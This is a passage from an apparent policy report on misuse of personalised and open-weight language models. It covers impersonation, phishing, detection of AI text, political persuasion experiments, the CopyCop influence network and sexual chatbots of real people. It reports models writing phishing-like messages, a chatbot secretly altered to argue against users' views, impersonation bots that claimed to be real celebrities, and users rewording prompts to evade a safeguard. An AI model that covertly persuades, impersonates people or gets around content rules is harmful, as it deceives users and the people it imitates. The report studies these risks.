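*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on judgement. The researchers built digital twins of real people by putting each person's answers to about 500 questions on their personality, finances, reasoning and background in GPT-4.1's prompt. In 19 new studies, they asked the twins and the real people the same questions and compared 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

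Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.75, which is an average miss of 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Random answers would have scored 0.63, and a model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and political party, did about as well as the full twins. The extra detail helped predict who would give higher or lower answers than other people, but the correlation was still only about 0.2.

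These twins learned from survey answers, and a model trained on years of someone's letters might do better or worse. But 500 answers contain a lot of information about a person's opinions, and they barely improved predictions of what that person would say next. A model that has learned someone's style from 75 emails is therefore unlikely to predict their opinions well.

Annoni and colleagues worry most about people who trust a supposed twin too much, such as a grieving relative talking to a model of the person who died, or a doctor using one to guess what an unconscious patient would want. The misconception could also help an impostor, because someone who believes that only the real person could write a certain way has less reason to check who is writing.

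### Fraud, bullying and cheating

Three of the Panza researchers, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, later argued in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) that good imitation now takes little money and little text, and that researchers and lawmakers have focused far more on fake images, voices and video. They expect three kinds of harm.

The first is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to get money or passwords. Criminals already tailor these messages to the recipient, and a personalised model would also let them imitate a sender the recipient knows. They could get the sender's writing from public posts or stolen correspondence, such as the emails hackers took from Sony Pictures. Iofinova and colleagues regard the imitated sender as a second victim, who may object to the use of their style even if nobody loses money.

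Bullying requires less skill, because the attacker probably knows the victim and already has messages from them. A classmate or former partner might write in the victim's name, sending their boss a rude resignation or a friend a false confession. The researchers trained models on the emails of two Enron employees, Jeff and Kay, and asked each model to write a confession to stealing from a friend's wallet. Jeff's version is short and believable. Kay's contains the line "I'm not doing it because I need it, but because I'm a thief", which very few people would write. When asked to write a message borrowing money for a broken phone, Kay's model added that she could only afford a beeper, presumably because the Enron emails are more than twenty years old. Both are errors of judgement or knowledge rather than style, and a bully could delete the sentences that contain them.

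The third harm is academic cheating. Iofinova and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Freeman in which 13% of students had edited AI text for their assignments and 5% had pasted it in unchanged. A model trained on a student's own essays would save the trouble of editing. It could also rewrite another scholar's work in the student's style.

Iofinova and colleagues also checked whether ordinary models would refuse to write harmful messages. They made four requests:

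- an angry resignation to a boss
- a confession of theft to a friend
- a letter asking parents to promote an online shop
- a plea for an urgent loan through an unfamiliar payment site

ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini wrote all four messages, although ChatGPT first asked for confirmation that the resignation should be angry. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't provide the resignation or the confession, but it wrote the letter to the parents. It recognised the loan request as phishing but still wrote a version that asked for a bank transfer instead.

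The test was small, with one attempt at each request, and didn't involve anyone's personal style. Much newer models have since replaced all five. More importantly, people resign angrily, confess to their friends and ask their parents for help, and the request doesn't show whether the message will go out under the user's own name. Refusing all such requests would frustrate many honest users without stopping most determined impostors, who could write the message themselves or use an uncensored model.

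Iofinova and colleagues argue that criminals could use a model trained on one person's writing to commit fraud, because imitation has become good and cheap, but they describe no actual case. They mention FraudGPT, a black-market service that writes malicious text for subscribers, but it isn't a model of a particular person.

### Objections and replies

One of the four objections Iofinova and colleagues discuss is that fraud is already a problem and personalisation doesn't make it worse. They concede that researchers still need to measure the effect, but say the threat is credible enough to act on now. They add that some of their proposed measures, such as controls on who can download models, would also help against ordinary fraud.

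This concession matters because an assessment of marginal risk needs to establish the extra harm. The available phishing research does little to establish it. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as ones written by communications professionals. So a criminal can already get professional-quality phishing without copying anyone's style. This result doesn't show whether a familiar style would fool more people.

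Newer experiments mostly vary the information a message contains about its recipient. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) changes the amount and type of workplace detail and asks people how convincing they find the message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses the target's social media posts. To test the claim by Iofinova and colleagues, researchers could send people the same request from a colleague they know, once in generic prose and once in the colleague's own style. I would guess that style matters less in a two-line request for a payment than in a long exchange between friends.

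Digital signatures offer a partial defence against impersonation. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient's device checks the code with a matching public key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid code, however good the imitation. Iofinova and colleagues think signatures are probably necessary, but point out that people have been slow to adopt them. Signatures also wouldn't stop a bully who has access to the victim's unlocked phone, because the phone would sign the bully's messages.

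A big advantage of signatures is that they don't become weaker as language models improve. The same is true of older habits, such as phoning the sender of an odd request for money on a number the recipient already has. This works against a human forger too.

The other two objections concern the role of researchers. The first is that every new technology brings risks and that defences will follow in time. Iofinova and colleagues answer that this leaves safety to chance, and that nobody can now restrict the open models already in circulation. The second is that scientists should develop methods and leave the consequences to somebody else. They reply that much of the work now comes from companies and hobbyists as well as academics, and that the people who build a technology are often the first to see how others could misuse it. These replies support publishing warnings and studying defences,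 but they don't show how large the risk is.

### Can software detect the imitations?

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, do fairly well against prompted imitations. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero classified at most 55% of any model's imitations as human writing, and often less than 20%. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that another detector, Pangram, flagged 97% of the prompted literary passages but only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models.

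In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) of Canada's National Research Council found a similar drop for social media posts. They fine-tuned four models on up to 2,000 tweets each. The tweets came from more than one person, so the models learned how people write on Twitter in general. They then generated posts on 11 contentious topics, such as abortion and Brexit, and tested detectors on equal numbers of human and AI posts, so guessing would be right half the time.

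GPTZero classified 94.5% of the posts correctly when the AI posts came from the ordinary GPT-4o, and about 50% when they came from a fine-tuned version. None of the four ready-made detectors exceeded 61% accuracy on any fine-tuned model. Dawkins and colleagues also trained a detector on posts from the same model it was tested on. It was 99.9% accurate for ordinary GPT-4o and about 72% accurate for the fine-tuned versions. A defender wouldn't have the attacker's private model to train on, and accuracy fell further when the researchers trained the detector on a closely related model instead.

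People also did poorly. In a test, 250 participants were 61% accurate on posts by the ordinary GPT-4o and 54% accurate on posts by the fine-tuned version.

Generated tweets are hard to detect because they are so short, and Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts. They studied only English text and two families of models. Social networks can also use other clues, such as how often an account posts and whether it acts together with others. Those clues help identify groups of fake accounts but are not much help with a single forged email.

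*PhantomHunter* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed for this situation, which looks for traits that a fine-tuned model shares with the model it came from. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of over 96% on text from fine-tuned models that the detector had never seen. Their models came from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. This promising result suggests that fine-tuning doesn't erase every trace of the original model. It would be more reassuring if somebody repeated it on short messages in one person's style.

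Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, found that detectors became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text and unfamiliar models, and that simple changes of style could cause errors. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) reports that many detectors did worse than chance on imitations of literary authors, because features that usually indicate a human writer were instead associated with machine-written text.

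Detecting machine-written text also doesn't establish whether a message came from its apparent sender, which is usually what the recipient wants to know. If David uses Panza to write his own emails, they are machine-written but still genuine. If a human forger writes to David's friends in his name, even a perfect detector will classify the message as human-written. If a detector wrongly flags an email that David typed himself, his friends may ignore a real request for help.

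## Political persuasion

The usual worry about imitation in politics is that it will change opinions. For example, somebody might make a model of a famous host and have it campaign for a candidate. This would combine three abilities that researchers have mostly tested separately: passing as a known person, arguing well enough to change minds, and adjusting the argument to the reader. Persuasion researchers call the last of these "personalisation", but "tailoring" is clearer here because a personalised model, in this report, imitates a speaker and may know nothing about the reader.

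### Speaking as a politician

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters could talk online with Dean.Bot, a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. A political action committee supporting Phillips had hired the start-up Delphi to build it. According to NY1 (2024), the chatbot answered people in real time and carried a notice that it was an AI tool. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI suspends startup that used GPT-4 model to impersonate presidential candidate* (2024) identifies the underlying model as GPT-4, a closed model.

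GZERO Media reports that the bot lasted only a few days before OpenAI shut it down and suspended the developer's access. In a statement to Reuters that Rappler published, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies "disallow political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". Delphi said it had misunderstood the rules. The OECD's *OpenAI Shuts Down Dean Phillips Impersonation Bot for Campaign Misuse* (2024), an entry in an AI incident database, records no direct harm.

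OpenAI could stop Dean.Bot because every answer came from its servers. If Delphi had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer could have relied only on the licence. Henderson and Lemley (2024) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They doubt that many of these terms would hold up in court, partly because copyright may not cover a model's weights.

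Dean.Bot's notice told visitors that they weren't talking to Phillips. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, tested impersonation without a notice. They took 520 answers given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* by 112 guests, about half of them politicians. For each answer, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to impersonate the guest and answer the same question, giving it only the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 Britons then rated the real and generated answers, believing they all came from the programme.

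People who saw one answer at a time rated the invented answers as more authentic than the real ones by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. When they saw both answers side by side, the gap shrank to 0.22. They gave real answers lower ratings when the researchers attributed them to the wrong guest, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

The format of the comparison favoured the model, because the real answers were transcripts of people speaking under pressure on live television, full of phrases such as "I think", while the model produced tidy paragraphs that stuck to the question. Written statements by the same politicians would have been harder to match. Still, the raters judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from the real ones, and this had little effect on how authentic they seemed. So people can believe that a politician said something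 a model invented, at least when they have no reason to be suspicious.

Herbold and colleagues didn't ask the model to promote a cause, and they didn't measure whether its answers changed anyone's opinion. Their experiment also didn't need open weights or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to matter more when the audience knows the person being impersonated well. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best fine-tuned model passed as a particular individual 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best prompted model.

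### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. These included closed models from OpenAI and xAI and open-weight Llama and Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion weights. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating ended up 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

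The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers then tried two ways of making open-weight Llama models more persuasive. They fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made almost no difference. They also trained a separate program to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. The Llama model wrote at least twelve replies at each turn, and the program picked one. This method added 2.32 points. It raised the smallest Llama tested, with 8 billion weights, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

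| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 for the two most persuasive models |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

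The experiment only partly supports Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass developers' safeguards. The small Llama model relied on a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, to pick its replies. Someone who wanted to avoid closed providers would need an open substitute, which the experiment didn't test, and data on which conversations had changed people's minds. The researchers had 56,283 such conversations, but the UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the study, doesn't let its researchers share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

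The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to cause the persuasion. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

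Newer models also outperform professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), closed models competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

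This advantage depended on speed and length. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A model convincingly imitating someone who writes short, casual messages couldn't fill them with dozens of facts either. The restricted models were still persuasive, but probably no more so than a skilled human ghostwriter.

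These experiments measured stated opinions, which are a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, such as one on nuclear disarmament. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

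The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Visitors to a site like Dean.Bot are probably already sympathetic, so getting supporters to act may be a more realistic use for an imitation of a politician than converting opponents. Signing a petition is easy, though, and the result may not extend to voting or volunteering.

None of these persuasion experiments had the model speak as a known person. Herbold and colleagues tested whether a model could imitate known people, but did not measure whether the imitations were persuasive. The central assumption of the famous-host scenario, that an argument becomes more convincing in a famous host's voice, therefore remains an open question.

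### Tailoring the argument to its reader

A campaign that knows a voter's age, party and worries could have a model write a different message for each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several versions of this in their 2025 experiments. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In others, they also used nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party, to train the model or to choose its replies. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

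One likely reason is that the untailored models could already read and respond to the participant's replies. The 0.43 points measure the added benefit of having information about the participant before the conversation starts. Tailoring might matter more in written advertisements, which can't respond to their readers, but the evidence on written messages is also mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which messages matched to people's personalities or values outperformed generic ones, and large studies that found little benefit over a strong generic message.

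*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that tailored appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. Someone working from old or mistaken data about voters could therefore do worse by tailoring than by sending everyone the same text.

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that gave GPT-4 demographic facts about its opponents in online debates. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 persuaded better than a human in roughly two-thirds of cases. That figure compares a tailored model with people, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tested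 tailoring, and recommends testing messages in real campaigns.

On current evidence, personal data about voters adds much less to a model's persuasiveness than the choice of model or an instruction to use facts.

### From paid conversations to campaigns

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics for money. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would otherwise sustain such a demanding conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building a general-purpose chatbot and recruiting 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks.

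After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly changed the chatbot for some participants. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's view of it. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject. The everyday chatbot ran on two models, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and the closed Claude Sonnet 5.

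| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and on the $1,500 payment it could easily have been zero. Weak persuasive ability doesn't explain this, since in a separate paid survey each model substantially changed opinions on basic income in a single conversation, though DeepSeek did so less than Claude.

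Opportunities to persuade were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it connects to everyday concerns such as jobs and money.

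Mentions also had little effect when they occurred. Correcting for people who never saw an argument doubles the estimated effect, but only to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but their opinions didn't change more. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

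The tenfold difference probably slightly exaggerates the weakness of hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but the effect of some hidden arguments weeks later. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was 0.099, a bit more than a quarter of the open one. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal, since those people may differ from the rest.

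Participants who used the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that altered its chatbot this way could therefore lose customers.

Political persuasion is in some ways harder for someone with an uncensored, fine-tuned open-weight model than for a chatbot company, because the company already has millions of users, whereas the individual has to find people who will talk to the model. Few people seek out political conversations with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in about 5.75%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis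 of 4.3 million chatbot conversations, found that political requests were often for practical help, such as summarising an immigration form, rather than statements of opinion.

Campaigns can contact voters first instead of waiting for them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. People may not welcome this. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Britons and Americans imagined a human campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue. They viewed the contact less favourably when it was meant to persuade them, and also when it came from a chatbot. People who dislike the idea of such contact may still be persuaded by it, since other research has found that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive.

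Any effect also has to last until people vote. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study of the debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. A conversation in the spring would therefore contribute little to a November vote, but one in the final week might still matter. The study did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

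In the experiments by Hackenburg's teams, a model argued for one side and nobody argued back. In a real election, opponents can reply, and they may have equally persuasive models. If both sides reach the same voters, much of the effect could cancel out, although a side with better access to models or voters would keep an advantage. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on subjects where people have firmer views than they do on basic income. They don't dismiss the risk entirely, since even a very small effect could decide a close election.

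### Influence operations that run their own models

The best-documented influence operation using open-weight models is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports more than 300 new sites in the first part of 2025, posing mostly as local media in the United States, France, Canada and Germany. The security company believes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence and a Moscow think tank.

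Recorded Future thinks CopyCop probably generates its articles with an uncensored version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights and runs on the network's own servers. Dougan has talked publicly about an uncensored Llama model, and in an interview with French television he showed code that calls a program for running models locally. Some articles also contain leftover text from the model, including a mention of its knowledge cutoff date. The exact model is less certain. Recorded Future identified two popular candidates partly because their cutoff date roughly matched, and its report is inconsistent about whether they derive from Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

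Dougan has complained that Western models are biased against Russia. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune one, but Recorded Future doesn't report finding a model trained on them.

Uncensored models also refuse fewer political requests; the test requests in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) included election disinformation. But much of CopyCop's output is rewritten articles from real news sites, and a closed model would probably accept many requests to rewrite them. Dougan's clearest advantage from using his own servers is that no provider can see his requests or close his account.

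Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can also make it worse at following instructions. Some CopyCop articles end with the model's comments on how it rewrote the text, and others contain requests for clearer instructions. The operators published the articles without deleting these passages, which suggests that they cared more about quantity than about fooling careful readers.

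The number of sites is a poor measure of their influence. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own fabricated stories or attracted mentions on social media. The rest were republishing ordinary news. The AI-written articles mainly serve to make a site look like a real newspaper. The material that spreads is mostly fake interviews, forged documents and doctored videos, shared by sympathetic influencers. Recorded Future reports that this material regularly gets high engagement on social media and has sometimes entered mainstream political debate. But engagement doesn't measure changes of opinion, because people also share stories they already agree with or want to mock.

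The experiments don't fill this gap. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by about 7 points immediately afterwards, but the researchers had paid them to read it. Fabricated stories can't have that effect on sites with hardly any visitors, however many of those sites there are.

Evidence from the US midterm elections of November 2026 mostly concerns tools other than open-weight models. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in October that all three countries were using AI in their campaigns. The models named as planning tools, ChatGPT and Claude, are closed. US officials feared that foreign governments would use the same tactics against the midterms, but it wasn't clear that they were.

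On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. People who asked those tools about Talarico could therefore receive the accusation from a source they trusted more than an anonymous post. The tools were closed, mainstream products, and the case doesn't show that an open-weight text model was involved.

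*PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* (Cook, 2026) found no public reports of visible Chinese activity aimed at the elections, but noted that researchers had paid little attention to the Chinese models that many US developers now use. If one of these models has a political slant, applications built on it could spread that slant without their developers intending to persuade anyone. Official monitoring may also have missed cases. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies before the vote.

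## Sexual content and sexual chatbots of real people

The imagined model of a famous host could also write pornography. Sexual writing isn't harmful in itself, and adults who use a chatbot to write erotic fiction or role-play sexual stories between invented characters don't harm anyone else. The harms discussed here arise when the writing involves a real person who hasn't consented to it, or when the material is illegal regardless of who appears in it.

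Someone can use a model to write a sexual story, confession or message and attribute it to a named person. The damage depends largely on who reads the text and whether they believe it. An obviously fictional story about a film star may distress the star, but a forged exchange of sexual messages sent to a teacher's employer could also get the teacher fired.

A chatbot that plays a real person can say new things in that person's name to many strangers at once. It can answer their questions, flirt with them and suggest meeting. The person may never see these statements, and so can't deny each one.

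A service can also produce material that is illegal to make or share, above all sexual material involving children. Consent is no defence here, and in many countries both the material and the service can be unlawful even if no identifiable person is involved.

### CarynAI

The best-known sexual chatbot of a real person was made with her permission. Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old influencer with 1.8 million Snapchat followers, released CarynAI in May 2023 with the start-up Forever Voices. Fans paid $1 a minute to talk to a "virtual girlfriend" that imitated her voice and personality. *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI's technology* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported that the chatbot earned $71,610 in its first week of testing and that 99% of its customers were men.

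Marjorie had authorised flirting but not explicit sex. Newshub's *Caryn Marjorie says her 'AI girlfriend' digital twin has gone rogue* (2023) quotes her describing the intended chatbot as "flirty and fun". She told Sternlicht that the chatbot didn't engage with sexual advances, but it described sexual scenarios in detail when Sternlicht raised the subject. Writers for The Conversation found that it also started sexual conversations itself.

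Marjorie said that the chatbot "was not programmed to do this" and that her team was working around the clock to stop it, according to PetaPixel's *Influencer Rents Out AI Version of Herself Which Immediately Goes Rogue* (2023). "Rogue" may be the wrong word, because the developers had built a girlfriend chatbot to please paying customers, and a language model tends to continue whatever its user begins.

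The service stopped working on October 23, 2023. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* links this to the arrest of Forever Voices' chief executive on suspicion of trying to set his own apartment on fire. Marjorie broke with the company and sold the rights to her digital version to another start-up, BanterAI, which aimed for a friendlier and less romantic chatbot. Users still became sexually aggressive, and Marjorie was more disturbed by how the chatbot played along than by what they wrote. She ended this version in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of it. The Conversation adds that Forever Voices had kept its own version after the break.

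CarynAI used a closed model rather than an open-weight one, at least at launch. Its developers analysed 2,000 hours of Marjorie's YouTube videos and combined the results with GPT-4, which they accessed through OpenAI's API. OpenAI could therefore have cut off the service, as it did with Dean.Bot eight months later.

Marjorie would have had even less control over a chatbot built on an open-weight model. She learned about CarynAI's replies by reading its chat logs. If a fan had trained a model on her videos and run it at home, she could not have read the chats, and there would have been no company for her to cut ties with.

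CarynAI did protect some of Marjorie's privacy. When Sternlicht asked about her family and birthday, it answered that it was a digital girlfriend without a factual biography. This mattered because stalkers had broken into Marjorie's home several times.

### Chatbots nobody agreed to

James Florence, a Massachusetts man who spent 16 years harassing women he knew, made at least three chatbots of one woman on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he gave them her personal and professional information. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real home address and invite the user over. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) identifies her as a university professor and the platforms as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which let users design chatbots for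 sexual conversation.

A federal court sentenced Florence to nine years in prison in July 2025. The sentence also covered hacked accounts, thousands of fake sexual images of several women and possession of child sexual abuse material (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, 2025). The professor received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers. But Florence had also posted the professor's details on at least 15 websites, and the agreed facts don't connect any particular message to a chatbot.

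Florence made the chatbots by filling in a profile on services that anybody could use, so he didn't need to fine-tune a model. The court documents don't identify the models behind these services. The professor's name, pictures and address were enough, and the chatbots didn't need to imitate her writing well because strangers didn't know how she wrote.

In 2017 Florence had done a cruder version of this without AI, by posting an advertisement on Craigslist, a classified advertising site, that appeared to be from the same woman seeking casual sex. The chatbots added to the risk because they could hold a conversation with each stranger at any hour without any effort from him.

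Large companies have hosted unauthorised chatbots too. In 2025 Reuters found dozens on Meta's platforms that used the names and likenesses of celebrities such as Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson without permission (KSL, *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*). Users made many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee made at least three. In several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars and routinely made sexual advances, according to the Taipei Times version of the story (2025). Meta ran these chatbots on its own services, so it could have checked and removed them.

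### Sexual uses of uncensored models

Someone who wants a sexual chatbot without a company's oversight can use an uncensored open-weight model, and many such models are made for sexual use. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of the 11,598 models they had labelled uncensored and found terms for sexual role-play in 3,446 (30%), other sexual content in 2,411 (21%) and sexual storytelling in 2,369 (20%). Only 413 had terms for offensive cybersecurity. The categories overlap, and the total includes compressed copies. The keyword method was 93% accurate in a manual check of 100 models.

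Sexual applications are less common on GitHub. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found there, 92 (6%) were sexual: 76 for role-play and 16 for storytelling. They averaged 3.7 stars, about half the average for all the applications. The most popular had 81 stars and used a model that its maker had fine-tuned for explicit content. 10a Labs describes most of the rest as small personal or niche projects.

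GitHub mainly hosts code that people install themselves, so it is a poor place to count commercial services. Lin and colleagues searched for these services separately, starting with 853 web applications from seven online directories. They judged that 188 probably offered uncensored text, identified models behind 65 of those, and confirmed that 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Of the 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and eight offered sexual storytelling. This share is high partly because two of the seven directories listed only sexual chatbots.

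About 71% of the 52 services charged for subscriptions or credits. Of the 52, 25 used a model whose licence restricted commercial use, so licences do not seem to have been much of an obstacle.

One of the services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, according to its page on the chat platform Discord. Memberships cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid, and treat this figure as a minimum. Muah.AI had renamed two uncensored models, apparently to hide their origin. It offered GPT-4 and other well-known models to customers on its more expensive plans.

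Muah.AI prohibits role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse and has begun to remove them. Lin and colleagues document illegal uses of such services and report that some users changed their prompts to get around the rule, but they don't estimate how common either is.

Both studies also class all sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious, which puts a service for lawful fiction between adults in the same category as one that produces child abuse material. The 92 GitHub applications and the 37 role-play services are evidence of demand for sexual fiction, but neither study separates invented characters from real people, so the share that impersonates a real person is unknown and possibly small.

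### A comparison with image models

Researchers know much more about image models of real people, which users adapt and share in much the same way as language models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable image-model variants made to depict particular people, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many of the models' descriptions signalled that their makers intended them for creating sexual images of people without their consent.

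Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models.

Users had already begun to save copies. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. Volunteers had uploaded them under names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching the site for a celebrity. A separate website matched the disguised copies to their original names. The report's title slightly overstates its evidence, since a model of a real person can also make harmless pictures or satire, and two of the models depicted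 Vladimir Putin. But most depicted famous women, and Civitai had banned them because people used them to make pornography.

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but it did not explicitly forbid models of real people. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a company spokesperson said it was always working to find content that broke its rules and asked the public to report examples. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of the users from the earlier investigation seemed to have kept their accounts, though some or all of their uploads were gone.

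Newer image models can produce a fake nude of someone from a single photograph, with no need for a model made for that person. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested how easily people could do this on Hugging Face Spaces. Spaces are demonstrations that run in a web browser with no installation.

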